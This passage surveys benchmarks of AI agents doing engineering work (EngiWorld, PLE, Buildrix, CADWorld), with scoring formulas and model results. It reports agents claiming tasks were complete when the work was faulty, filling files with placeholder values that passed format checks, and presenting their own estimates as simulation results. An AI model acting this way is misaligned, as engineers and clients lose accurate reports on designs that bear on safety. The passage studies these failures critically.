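Readability is even harder to measure by simulation. Zhang and colleagues had experts tidy the eight disordered Simulink diagrams mentioned earlier by moving blocks and rerouting lines, without altering any component, setting or connection. This removed every overlap between blocks and reduced the density of crossing lines by 23 to 85%. These changes don't affect the simulation, so the tidy and untidy versions would receive the same score in any scenario.

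An evaluator could easily add the number of overlaps and crossings to the score. But a neat diagram can still have misleading labels or put related functions in unrelated places. A more direct test would be to give the model to an engineer who has never seen it, ask for a small change, and record how long the change takes and whether it breaks anything.

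## Can agents work inside professional engineering software?

Engineers rarely finish a product in one program. A sensor's circuit board might come from one application, its plastic case from another and the heat calculation from a third, and each program has to read files from the previous one. SimuVerity and CADEngBench each concentrate on one kind of file. EngiWorld tests whether agents can operate the programs and transfer work from one to the next.

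### The tasks in EngiWorld

Gao and colleagues had experts collect tasks from user guides, forums and textbooks for 26 applications. Seven are for CAD, seven for CAE, four for EDA, four for BIM and two for CAM. The other two, Blender and ZBrush, are for digital content creation, such as modelling objects for films and games. The list includes both commercial programs, such as SolidWorks, ANSYS and Revit, and free ones, such as FreeCAD and KiCad.

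The agent uses the command line in 691 of the 1,301 tasks and the graphical interface, with mouse and keyboard, in the other 610. Most command-line tasks allow 100 turns and most graphical tasks allow 200, where a turn is one call to the model. The verifier also checks whether the agent completed a graphical task by running a script.

| Task type | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
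| Single-software execution | Build, change or simulate a design in a named program | 931 |
| Software selection | Choose a suitable program from several, then do the task in it | 140 |
| Vision-guided modelling | Build a model from reference drawings | 120 |
| Design optimisation | Improve a measure such as mass or layout cost within constraints | 40 |
| Cross-software coordination | Take a design through several named programs in order | 60 |
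| Open-environment engineering | Solve a problem on a computer with no engineering software installed, by any route | 10 |

### From file to score

One AutoCAD task requires a drawing with 23 staggered tube holes. The verifier reopens the exported drawing and reads the position and radius of each hole, so an export error counts against the agent, as it would if a colleague received the file. Dimensions need only fall within a tolerance, but connections must match exactly. In a KiCad task where eight data lines join a processor to a memory chip, an agent that swapped two lines would fail.

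For every task type except design optimisation, the score is

S = φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φ_K

where each φ is 1 if the files meet one of the K criteria and 0 if they don't. A single miss makes the product zero. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol designed a mount for a circuit board but left 3.7 cubic millimetres of plastic in a mounting hole, where the verifier allowed 0.1. The mount scored zero. That is strict but reasonable, because a lump 1.5 mm across could stop a screw from going in.

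Optimisation tasks can earn part of a mark:

Q = F × q

F is 1 if the design meets every engineering constraint and 0 otherwise, and q is a quality score from 0 to 1. Some tasks measure improvement over a starting design:

q = (m − m_base) / (m_ref − m_base)

Here m is the agent's result, m_base the starting value and m_ref the value that a good reference design achieves. If a bracket starts at 100 g and the reference weighs 80 g, a valid 85 g bracket scores 0.75. Other tasks use a cost c and a fixed scale λ:

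q = max(0, 1 − λc)

One KiCad task uses this second formula. The agent has to rearrange a circuit board with four movable components. The starting layout has a cost of 64.21 and a score of 0.647, so λ must be about 0.0055. Gemini 3.7 Flash moved all four components to their target positions and shortened the copper tracks from 53.16 to 40.17 mm. Its closest spacing was 4.62 mm, well above the required 2 mm, so F was 1. The cost fell to 3.21, which gives

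Q = 1 × (1 − 0.0055 × 3.21) = 0.982

The overall score, EngiScore, is 100 times the sum of all S and Q values, divided by the number of tasks. In a set of 306 tasks, this layout adds 0.32 points.

The cost formula is generous, because it gives the starting layout almost two thirds of the marks. In a ZBrush task, Gemini scored 0.804 for a valid surface that was worse than the starting one, which scored 0.880. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a positive score needn't mean an improvement. Across all seven models, 53 optimisation runs earned partial credit, averaging about 0.83, and 38 of them were on KiCad layouts or ZBrush surfaces. Much of that credit may be due to the starting designs. The improvement formula would be fairer for these tasks too.

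In an audit, the verifiers accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample, after some repairs, and all 85 alternative solutions. They also rejected all 42 faulty submissions, but these were easy to reject because they were either empty or consisted of a report with no design files. The audit gives no figures for designs with subtler faults.

### What seven models achieved

Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 306 of the tasks, at the highest reasoning effort each model supports:

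| Model | Overall | Command line | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 48.6 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 26.3 | 35.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 37.2 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 48.3 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.3 | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 31.5 | 1.0 |

The models date from July to September 2026, so newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. There is no human score for comparison. The averages also include digital content tasks, on which every model did best.

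All seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks, and all seven solved 30. Just over half of the 129 needed only one program, so the difficulty isn't confined to long workflows. Machining was the weakest field, with no model scoring above 12.5 on the 16 CAM tasks.

Gao and colleagues measured how much each extra demand lowers agents' scores by comparing the other task types with single-software tasks in the same programs, with the same model and interface. Agents kept 68% of their single-software score when they had to work from a drawing, 64% when they had to optimise, 30% when they had to choose the program, and 11% when they had to coordinate several programs. Six of the 168 cross-software runs succeeded. All six used the command line and came from two tasks, both of which involve passing a building model between programs.

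### Screen or command line?

Every model scored lower by screen than at the command line. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within half a point of Claude Opus 5 at the command line but succeeded on only three of the 148 screen tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the command-line and screen sets contain different tasks and programs. But even among single-software tasks, the seven models averaged 46 at the command line and 19 by screen.

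Part of the reason is that screen work takes more steps. A short script can place all 23 tube holes at once, while an agent with a mouse has to find each menu and field. The turn limit ended 55% of the failed screen runs, compared with 36% of the failed command-line runs. Agents also had trouble opening drawings. When the evaluators put reference drawings in the brief instead of leaving them as files, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on screen-based drawing tasks rose from 15.0 to 31.7.

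Studies that give screen and command-line agents the same general desktop tasks have found a different pattern. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 440 matched tasks in 18 applications. The best screen agent passed 59.1%, and the best command-line agent passed 48.2% with its original set of prepared commands. Adding more commands raised the command-line result to 69.3%, but the researchers used the verifier to guide the additions, which may have inflated it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of 343 tasks by screen and 67.2% at the command line, but took over four times as long by screen. The better interface therefore seems to depend on whether a program has commands for the job and how many steps the agent can take.

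### Agents that report success on faulty work

Gao and colleagues analysed 1,506 failed runs. In 712 of them the agent reported that it had finished, and in 706 it ran out of turns. The agent reported failure in only 48.

The two best models failed mostly by stopping too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol reported completion in 162 of its 186 failed runs and never reported failure. At most 120 of its 306 runs earned any credit, so its reports of completion were wrong more often than right. Claude Opus 5 reported completion in 124 of its 167 failed runs. A firm using either model would have to check every file, even when the model reported that the task was complete.

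Many of these faults were measurable. In one run, Gemini 3.7 Flash cut a channel from the wrong face of the lid for a microfluidic device, which carries liquid through tiny channels. Parts of the lid that should have been hollow were solid, and vice versa. The agent would have found the mistake if it had reopened the file and tested a few points.

Letting agents look at pictures of their work is a weaker check. On 60 command-line tasks without a reference drawing, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 48.1 to 41.5 when it could view images, while Gemini's rose from 33.3 to 36.6. These differences of about four and two tasks may be due to chance, but they give no reason to rely on pictures.

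### The same designs by a prescribed route and a free one

The ten open-environment tasks are rewritten cross-software tasks. Each keeps its engineering target but no longer specifies which programs to use or in what order. Four of the original tasks were also among the 306, so every model attempted both versions of them.

One task is to design a black plastic mount for a circuit board with two heaters. The mount needs a tray, a separate lid, four supports for the board and a 36 mm opening above each heater. In the prescribed version, the agent has to extract the board's shape in KiCad, build the enclosure in OpenSCAD, assemble the parts and check clearances in FreeCAD, and render a picture in Blender. It must deliver 18 files, including reports and a log of the programs it used. In the free version, the agent can install any software and has to deliver one STEP file. In both versions, the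 agent works from the command line and has up to 150 turns.

| Task | Successes, prescribed route | Successes, free route | Models that succeeded by the free route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02: enclosure for a voltage regulator | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | None |
| 04 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| 05 | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 | All except Kimi K3 |
| 09: mount for the heated board | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
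| Total | 0 of 28 | 13 of 28 | |

Gao and colleagues conclude that handoffs between applications are the main obstacle. They may be right, but the comparison changes several things, including the number of files. Suppose an agent builds a correct design 46% of the time, as in the free version, and has a 90% chance of getting each of the other 17 files right. It would deliver a complete package about 8% of the time, or roughly twice in 28 runs, even if moving data between programs were no harder than any other step. To isolate the effect of handoffs, evaluators could prescribe the programs but ask for only the STEP file, or ask for all 18 files and let the agent choose the programs.

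It is also unclear how many of the 28 failures involved a bad design. On the heated-board mount, Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped after 44 turns with a program log of 478 bytes, below the 500-byte minimum, so the run failed before the verifier checked the geometry. Qwen3.8 Max used all 150 turns without delivering the log. Both models passed the free version by scripting FreeCAD, Gemini in 41 turns and Qwen in 30.

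### Engineering ability or compliance?

Some of the prescribed requirements have little to do with engineering. A log that is 22 bytes too short doesn't affect how well a mount fits. Another cross-software task required a load on the end of a metal part, defined as a force or a displacement. The agent entered a pressure of 11.111 megapascals on a 30 by 3 mm face, which comes to 1,000 newtons, about the intended load. The run failed because the agent had defined the load as a pressure.

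Still, a firm may have good reasons to insist on a procedure. It may need to show a client which program produced a result, or keep the intermediate files so that a colleague can move a connector on the board and update the case to match. Its own scripts may also depend on exact names. In the EngiWorld run with the wrong column name, the agent had produced all 18 files, but the verifier couldn't find the diameter of one hole. A person would probably have spotted the column, but a script that orders screws would have missed it too.

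The prescribed version therefore tests whether an agent can deliver a design within someone else's process, so a score of zero is poor evidence that the agent can't design the part. Reporting the geometry, handoffs and paperwork separately would be more useful, since a firm might be happy to fix the paperwork itself.

Agents can follow a prescribed process much better with suitable tools. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested structural-engineering workflows that run from interpreting the requirements, through a structural model and its analysis, to a final report. With generic tools, agents passed the check on the structural model in 87.0% of runs but completed the whole workflow in only 22.0%. With tools made for the workflow and a shared record of every artifact, they completed it in 82.9%. The same team built the tools and the test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.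 Still, the result suggests that some of the failures in EngiWorld occurred because the agents had little help moving work between programs.

### Files that the next engineer can edit

The free version's single STEP file is also limiting because the format preserves a part's geometry but generally not the sketches, constraints and sequence of operations that produced it. A colleague could measure the heated-board mount but couldn't widen it by changing one number in the original sketch.

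*CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the native FreeCAD file, which keeps that information. Its 200 tasks range from sketching a circle to planning how a machine will cut a part from a block. Agents work only through the screen. The file must pass every check, so it can fail even if the shape is right, for example because the agent used the wrong operations.

One expert passed 87.0% of the tasks, with an average of 26.5 actions. GPT-5.4 passed 17.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0%, while none of the other five models exceeded 7.5%. No model passed any of the 15 machining tasks, which fits the low CAM scores in EngiWorld. The models also failed all three tasks on simulating loads and both on technical drawings, but those are too few tasks to prove much.

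These scores probably understate what current agents can do. Dong and colleagues tested older models than EngiWorld did, and limited each run to 100 steps and each response to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), including the model's reasoning. Half of Claude Opus 4.8's runs ended without a saved file. In EngiWorld, Claude Opus 5 passed 44.6% of the single-software screen tasks with 200 turns and full reasoning effort. The tasks differ too, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to better models. But the older agents were slow. GPT-5.4 took 40 steps to sketch a circle with a radius of 10 mm, while the expert took eight.

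Dong and colleagues also gave the seven models 50 of the tasks with only a command line. The best models did about as well as they had when operating the software on screen, and MiniMax M3, which had solved none of the 200 tasks on screen, solved six. But the most common cause of failure, accounting for 142 of 320 cases, was a file with the wrong internal structure. The agents' scripts had produced parts that engineers could not edit in the usual way. FreeCAD scripts can create editable sketches and features, so better instructions might prevent this. Until then, a command-line test that checks only the finished shape may overstate an agent's ability.

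### A team of agents with its own tools

Professional engineering programs were designed for people, which makes them harder for agents to use. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by connecting agents to a few prepared tools. *EngiAI* (Molinari, Felten and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a supervisor directs seven specialised agents. Together they can work out where a part needs material, search documents, run jobs on a computing cluster and control a 3D printer.

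On a beam-design problem, proprietary models completed 96 to 97% of the work on average, while small open models completed 55 to 78%. In a separate test that required finding the right settings in documents, the agents scored almost perfectly with document search and close to zero without it, so they weren't simply guessing or remembering the settings.

The models had much more trouble with conditional instructions, such as rerunning a design with different settings if the first result misses its target. On a problem in photonics, the study of devices that guide light, completion of these instructions fell to between 20 and 53%. The models also differed on long jobs: one completed every step of training a machine-learning model on the cluster in all of its runs, while another managed only 50%. Prepared tools can save the agent from searching through menus and dealing with mismatched files,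 but it still has to read each result and decide what to do next, as an engineer does after almost every simulation.

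## Can agents complete whole engineering assignments?

The tasks in EngiWorld come from user guides, forums and textbooks. At work, an engineer is more likely to get a message from a colleague and a folder of documents. PLE, which Han and colleagues at Google published in October 2026, imitates that situation. It has 85 tasks: 30 in mechanical engineering, 27 in electrical, 18 in civil and 10 in structural. Practising engineers wrote 44 of them from start to finish. AI agents built the other 41 from engineers' briefs, and engineers then checked them.

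### From a colleague's request to a finished memo

One of the engineer-written tasks concerns a surety bond, which guarantees that a contractor will finish a job. A manager tells the agent that the cost estimate for Phase 3 has to go to the bond broker once someone has checked Section 2 against the plans. The manager wants the corrected subtotal for Section 2, a revised bond figure, and a table of every quantity or price that changed, with the drawing that shows the right value. The agent must put all of this in a memo for the manager to sign, with a set date, file name and folder.

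The agent has to find the relevant documents among meeting minutes, emails and outdated revisions. It needs the cost spreadsheet, three drainage sheets from a nine-sheet set of plans, and a report on water levels in the drains. It then compares the quantities, applies the pricing rules and writes the memo.

One rubric criterion, with a weight of 10, requires the memo to give the corrected subtotal as $1,303,717.70. An agent that misread the length of one pipe would fail this criterion and probably get a line of the table wrong too. The bond figure might still be right, because it is rounded.

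The co-authored tasks are mostly design work and require the agent to produce 4.9 files on average, compared with 1.1 for the engineer-written tasks. In one co-authored task, the agent receives a 3D model of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets. It has to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers overhead, keeping the routes short and reaching every row without collisions. A program checks the finished model and gives it zero if it finds a serious clash or a row without service.

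### Scoring safety and cost together

For 37 of the 41 co-authored tasks, each item that the agent delivers receives the score

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here p is the share of constraints that the item meets. G is the gate: it is 1 if the item meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ measures quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a "naive" design that complies with the rules but that nobody has tried to improve. If the aim is a low cost, then

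O = c_bound / c and O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive)

where c is the cost of the agent's design, c_bound is a cost that no compliant design can beat, and O_naive is the value of O for the naive design. A negative O′ counts as zero.

Suppose the bound is $100,000, the naive design costs $150,000 and the agent's design costs $120,000. O is 0.833 for the agent's design and 0.667 for the naive one, so O′ is 0.5. If the agent meets 19 of 20 constraints, p is 0.95, and the score depends on which constraint it missed:

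| Design | Constraints met | Hard constraints | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's design, one soft constraint missed | 19 of 20 | All met | $120,000 | 0.68 |
| Agent's design, one hard constraint missed | 19 of 20 | One broken | $120,000 | 0.38 |
| Naive design | 20 of 20 | All met | $150,000 | 0.40 |
| Design that reaches the bound | 20 of 20 | All met | $100,000 | 1.00 |

The gate rightly stops an unsafe design from earning credit for being cheap. But the unsafe design still scores 0.38, almost as much as the safe, expensive one, even though only the safe one is ready to build without going back to the engineer.

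### What the best agents achieved

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 50.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 48.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 45.2%. Four older models scored below 7%.

Scores varied widely around the average. In every run, Claude Opus 5.5 scored above 90% on seven tasks and zero on two. Its median task score was 43.5%. It did best in civil engineering (69.9%) and worst in mechanical engineering (40.5%). It scored 46.6% in structural engineering, but all ten structural tasks are co-authored, so that score may reflect how the tasks were made as much as the discipline itself.

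The best agent almost always delivered something. Only 11 of its 255 runs (4%) scored zero, compared with 23% of runs across all the models. It lost marks mainly because only 41.3% of its items in the co-authored tasks met every hard constraint.

The formula shows where its score on those tasks came from. Its items met 91% of their constraints on average, and an agent that did this but always broke a hard one would score 36%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.0% on the co-authored tasks. So roughly three quarters of its score came from the number of constraints it met, and only a quarter from safe designs that improved on the naive one. (The split is approximate because four of the tasks use other scoring rules.)

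### Tasks made harder until an agent struggled

PLE's scores are low partly because of how Han and colleagues made the co-authored tasks. An agent called the Creator collects real engineering documents and writes the task and its grader. Another agent, the Solver, then attempts the task, typically three times, without access to the grader. As long as the Solver's average score is above a set level, the Creator reads the Solver's logs, works out what made the task easy, and makes it harder, for example by adding constraints. Engineers then check the task and may make it harder still.

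A test made this way would produce low scores even if agents were good at engineering. If an agent can do 70 of a firm's 100 jobs well, but an evaluator draws the test only from the other 30, the agent will look useless. PLE's method is less extreme because the Creator changes easy tasks instead of discarding them. But its scores still don't measure what share of a firm's ordinary work an agent could do.

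Han and colleagues had good reasons for wanting hard tasks. Older engineering tests now leave little room for improvement. In Frontier-Eng, for example, the best agent beats the starting solution on 97.9% of the tasks. Testing each task on a strong agent keeps PLE from becoming too easy, and helps guard against tasks that models can answer from their training data. The Solver's shortcuts are also visible in the logs, and removing them makes a task better as well as harder. The Creator must draw difficulty from the engineering documents, never from vague instructions or hidden traps.

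The engineer-written tasks didn't go through the redesign, so they give some idea of how much it matters. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 53.1% on them, only about five points more than on the co-authored tasks, so PLE would probably be hard for agents even without the redesign. The comparison is rough, though, because the two groups contain different work and are marked differently. Publishing the Solver's score on the first draft of each task would be more informative.

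The method may also be unfair to Claude Opus 5, the model that acted as Solver. Opus 5 did badly on the final version of every co-authored task, perhaps in some cases by bad luck, since scores on a single task vary considerably between runs. Gemini 4 Argon finished just ahead overall, with 43.2% to 42.6%, but that order might not hold on tasks chosen without reference to either model.

### Agents against the engineers who did the work

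Han and colleagues report no scores for human engineers, so it is hard to say how good 50.6% is. Even an excellent engineer might not reach 100%, because the cost bound is a lower limit that may be impossible to reach. In the earlier example, if the cheapest possible design cost $105,000, a flawless version of it would score 0.91.

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human engineers on eight building-engineering projects that the engineers had already completed, such as modelling a heat pump, predicting how many people will occupy a building, and shifting a building's electricity use to other times of day. The study tested six models at three levels of reasoning effort on up to three versions of each project, for 414 runs in all.

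On clearly specified tasks, the agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers averaged 84. An agent took nine minutes on average, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each project.

The two averages make the engineers and the agents look closer than they were. The engineers scored only 27 and 56 on two of the projects, where the pass marks were close to their own results, so they must have averaged about 98 on the other six to reach 84 overall. Their 100% success rate was guaranteed, because Jiang and colleagues accepted a project only if the engineer's own result passed. The engineers' hours probably include time spent working out what the project needed, which the agents received in writing.

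Still, an engineer's result isn't always the best possible. On the heat-pump project, the engineer's method scored 94.4 because it didn't account for the pump running differently in cold weather. In 11 runs, agents noticed this by checking the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, and scored at least 99.5. When the instructions included the engineer's method, 15 of 18 runs followed it step by step and also scored 94.4. Across all the projects, adding the engineers' advice lowered the agents' average from 77 to 74.

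Some agents also received credit for work they hadn't done. On a task that involved collecting weather data, agents in nine runs filled the files with placeholder values. The files passed the format checks and scored 50.

### Is the problem the request or the design?

Rewriting the request had the largest effect in Buildrix. Jiang and colleagues asked each engineer to describe the project as if assigning it to a colleague. The engineer then answered questions generated by a language model until the request was clear on seven points, including the data to use, the files to deliver and how the work would be scored. This took a median of 16 rounds and 65 minutes of the engineer's time. On the seven projects with both versions, the agents' average score rose from 27 with the original request to 75 with the clarified one, and their success rate rose from 5% to 76%.

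Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to using current agents in building engineering appears to be how people specify the work rather than what the agents can do.

Much of the improvement, however, had little to do with engineering. A language model reviewed the 120 failures on the original requests and attributed 101 to unclear requirements. In most of those, the agent had done reasonable work but delivered it in a form that the scoring program couldn't check, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones. On the weather task, all nine Claude runs collected the right data but failed because the files had no columns for coordinates, which the request hadn't mentioned. A human engineer given the same request might well have left them out too, and a colleague receiving the files would have used the data anyway or asked for the coordinates.

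PLE's results suggest a different barrier. Its briefs specify which files to deliver, and the bond task even includes the file name, yet the best agent averaged only 50.6%. Han and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is producing a completely safe and feasible design while keeping its cost down.

Differences between the tasks help reconcile the two conclusions. Five of the eight Buildrix projects are about operating and controlling buildings, and much of the work is fitting models to data or making forecasts. An agent can write a program for this, measure the error and try again within minutes. The clear requests also include the scoring rules and pass marks. In PLE, the agent never sees the grader and must find many of the requirements in the project files, often satisfying about 30 constraints at once.

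A clear request therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. To show what else limits agents in PLE, an experiment could give them a list of every requirement that applies, with its value and source, and leave the rest of the task unchanged. If the share of items that meet every hard constraint rose from 41% to 90%, the main problem would be finding the requirements. If the share barely changed, the problem would be the design work itself.

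### Engineering in broader tests of paid work

Several tests cover professional work in general, but they contain little engineering, and their latest headline scores combine all the professions.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work. OpenAI's list of occupations includes mechanical engineers and industrial engineers. The public set of 220 tasks has five per occupation, so these two account for only ten.

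In *GDPval*, experts compare an AI's work with that of a professional in their own occupation, without knowing which is which. In 2025 they judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good in 47.6% of comparisons. By August 2026, the highest score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard, which uses the same 220 tasks, was 79.9%, though its scoring may differ.

Expert preference is a useful measure for a report or a slide deck but a weak safety check, because an expert might prefer the clearer of two drawings without noticing that one of its beams is too small. GDPval also leaves out work that requires proprietary software, including many of the programs engineers use every day.

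One GDPval experiment supports part of the conclusion from Buildrix. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Human experts graded this work, so the decline can't be due only to an automated grader rejecting files in the wrong format.

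*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 long tasks that require several applications. The tasks are divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026). The best agent scored 24.0% in January 2026. APEX-Agents has no engineering tasks, but PLE uses the same task format and a similar kind of rubric.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is rapid progress on paid work, but the overall score doesn't show whether agents improved as much on technical designs as on other work such as video editing.

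*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns projects that took professionals days or weeks into tasks that are mostly marked by programs. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, 16 of the 122 public tasks are in engineering, including one on laying out a circuit board in KiCad. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average score of 77.4%, but it fully completed only 56 of the tasks (45.9%). This overall result doesn't show how many of the 16 engineering tasks it completed, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

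One task in the original version required the agent to simulate the injection of plastic into a mould and report the pressures, clamping force, cooling time and part weight, each within 1% of a hidden reference. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how to use the simulation software and received partial credit, a score of 0.476, for a results file in which some numbers were its own estimates and had not come from a completed simulation.

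## How much of engineering do the frameworks cover?

No framework samples all of engineering. The table compares the main ones, using the six eAGI levels as a common scale for the kind of thinking their tasks require. Entries with an asterisk are judgements based on task descriptions, and the rest come from the frameworks' own publications.

| Framework | Tasks | Disciplines | Highest eAGI level | Scope | Behaviour | Codes and standards |
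|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eAGI proposal | 21 sample questions | Any physical system and its controller; the samples are all on drone propulsion | Reflect | Component to whole system | Static and dynamic | A label for each question |
| EngiBench | 1,760 | Systems and control 939, chemical and biological 467, physical and structural 354 | Create, in 43 problems* | Mostly component and subsystem* | Static and dynamic* | Little or none* |
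| EngDesign | 101 | Control 18, signal processing 18, digital hardware 17, structures 13, robotics 10, operating systems 8, mechanical systems 7, computer architecture 5, analogue circuits 5 | Create* | Component and subsystem* | Static and dynamic* | Little or none* |
| Frontier-Eng | 47 | Computing and quantum 10, optics and communications 10, physical sciences and design 10, operations research 9, robotics and energy 8 | Create* | Component and subsystem* | Static and dynamic* | Little or none* |
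| SimuVerity | 101 | Ten domains, from power electronics to biomedical systems, with 9 to 11 tasks each | Create* | Subsystem to whole system* | Dynamic | Little or none* |
| EngiWorld | 1,301 | CAD, CAE, CAM, BIM, EDA and digital content creation | Create* | Component to building* | Mostly static* | Design rules, but few legal codes* |
| PLE | 85 | Mechanical 30, electrical 27, civil 18, structural 10 | Create* | Subsystem to whole site* | Mostly static* | Yes, including legally binding codes |
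| Buildrix | 8 | Building operation and control 5, performance modelling 1, occupants 1, data 1 | Create* | Subsystem to whole building* | Mostly dynamic* | Little or none* |

All seven benchmarks include some design work, though in EngiBench it makes up only about 2% of the problems. None has tasks at the Reflect level.

PLE is the only framework in which codes play a large part. In its co-authored tasks, the agent has to list every requirement it applied, with the clause and the value, and the grader checks the list. SimuVerity is strongest on behaviour over time, since its scenarios include startup, sudden faults and recovery. Real projects often require an engineer to handle both codes and behaviour over time. For example, a hospital's emergency power supply must have cables that satisfy the electrical code and a generator that can pick up the load without a damaging dip in voltage. An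 agent could do well on both benchmarks without having to combine the two skills.

The benchmarks also differ in what the agent must produce. Only about 31 of the 249 files required in PLE are CAD drawings or 3D models, and most of the others are reports, schedules and workbooks. In EngiWorld, the agent mainly produces models, drawings and simulation results.

### What counts as engineering?

Han and colleagues count only 13 of EngDesign's 101 tasks, 3 of Frontier-Eng's 47 and 143 of EngiBench's 1,760 problems as professional physical engineering. They describe the 13 EngDesign tasks as generic exercises in sizing structural members and arranging material, so these are presumably the benchmark's 13 structural tasks. That would leave out EngDesign's seven tasks on mechanical systems and five on analogue circuits, although mechanical and electrical engineering are two of PLE's own disciplines.

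The narrow count suits Han and colleagues, who are interested in hospitals, campuses, and power and water networks, where a licensed professional signs off each design against legally binding codes. It would be an odd definition of engineering in general, because it would exclude much of the work of designing drones, batteries and chips. It would probably also exclude the delivery drone in the eAGI proposal.

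Neema and colleagues use a different definition, which includes circuits and controllers but would exclude EngDesign's eight operating-system tasks because they are software. Digital hardware is harder to classify, because a chip is a physical object but engineers specify most of its logic in code.

Frontier-Eng has more borderline cases. *Frontier-Eng* lists seven tasks that involve making software faster, such as encryption routines and programs for graphics chips, and nine in operations research. The tasks on factory schedules and stock levels among these nine could reasonably count as industrial engineering, but another is to rebalance an investment portfolio. Together, the software and operations research tasks make up a third of the benchmark.

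EngiWorld's disputed category is digital content creation. Every model Gao and colleagues tested got its highest score there, so leaving the category out would lower every overall score and might change the ranking. Qwen3.8 Max was the best of the seven at digital content and came third overall, only 0.4 points ahead of fifth place, so it would probably rank lower without those tasks.

### How the mix of tasks affects the ranking

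Even evaluators who agree on a definition have to decide how much each field should count. An overall score is a weighted average,

P = Σ w_d p_d

where p_d is the pass rate in domain d and w_d is that domain's share of the total. In EngDesign, these shares simply follow the uneven mix of tasks. The pass rates in *Toward Engineering AGI* make it possible to try other weights:

| Model | Reported average | Nine domains weighted equally | Structural tasks only |
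|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| o4-mini-high | 34.0% | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| o3-high | 33.6% | 32.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 22.9% | 50.0% |

"High" means the model ran with more reasoning effort. Equal weights reverse the order of the top three. If only the structural tasks count, as Han and colleagues' definition seems to imply, Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from last to first among these four models.

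The gaps between the top three are too small to support a ranking, and o3's figures are also inconsistent. Its domain percentages imply 96 passes in 288 attempts, or 33.3%, but its reported average of 34.4% would need 99 passes. (The 288 attempts are three on each of 96 tasks, so five of the 101 tasks seem to be missing from the results.) The figures for o4-mini-high and o3-high are consistent. If o3's domain results are right, it was already behind both of them before reweighting. If the average is right instead, at least one domain result is too low, and o3's place in the equally weighted ranking depends on which.

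Weighting matters less when scores are similar across fields or the fields are similar in size. Giving PLE's four disciplines equal weight would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score only from 50.6% to 51.9%. SimuVerity's domains are nearly equal in size, so reweighting them would make little difference.

An overall average uses one set of weights, and no set is right for everyone. o3 passed none of the analogue chip design tasks, so a company that does this work should expect a pass rate of zero, while a robotics company might expect 63%. A firm that does 60% structural work and 40% control would get an average of 33% from o3 and 43% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If evaluators publish the score and the number of tasks for every domain, readers can calculate an average weighted for their own work.

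### Work that is barely tested

Some kinds of work would count for almost nothing under any weighting, because the benchmarks contain so little of them.

Finding one's own mistakes is an example. The benchmarks mark the finished work, so an agent gains nothing by admitting that part of it is unsound. Jiang and colleagues describe a project on shifting a building's electricity demand, which required a simulation in EnergyPlus, a standard building simulator. Claude agents searched the computer, found an installed copy and scored 100 on every run with clear instructions. GPT agents instead used their own simplified models. Eight runs ended with these substitute results and a placeholder where the simulation file should have been. The files looked valid, and Jiang and colleagues worry that engineers will check less as agents improve. A test could award marks for saying plainly that the simulation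 didn't run, since a client who knew this could fix the installation.

The benchmarks also don't require agents to find out what a client wants. Buildrix comes closest, but a separate language model questioned the engineers, while the agents asked nothing. Almost a third of that model's 361 questions were about the scoring rubric, which a real client wouldn't have. Jiang and colleagues mention software engineering tests that remove key details from a request and let the agent recover them from a simulated user.

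The same method would work for engineering. In the stirred-tank example, an evaluator could omit from the brief how much the customer minds a small temperature error, and see whether the agent asks.

Neema et al. include working with colleagues among the five traits they require of an eAGI agent, but no framework in the table measures it. Jiang et al. list one general test, CollabSkill, that pairs 93 real workers with agents on 165 tasks. The tasks come from GDPval and APEX, both of which contain little engineering.

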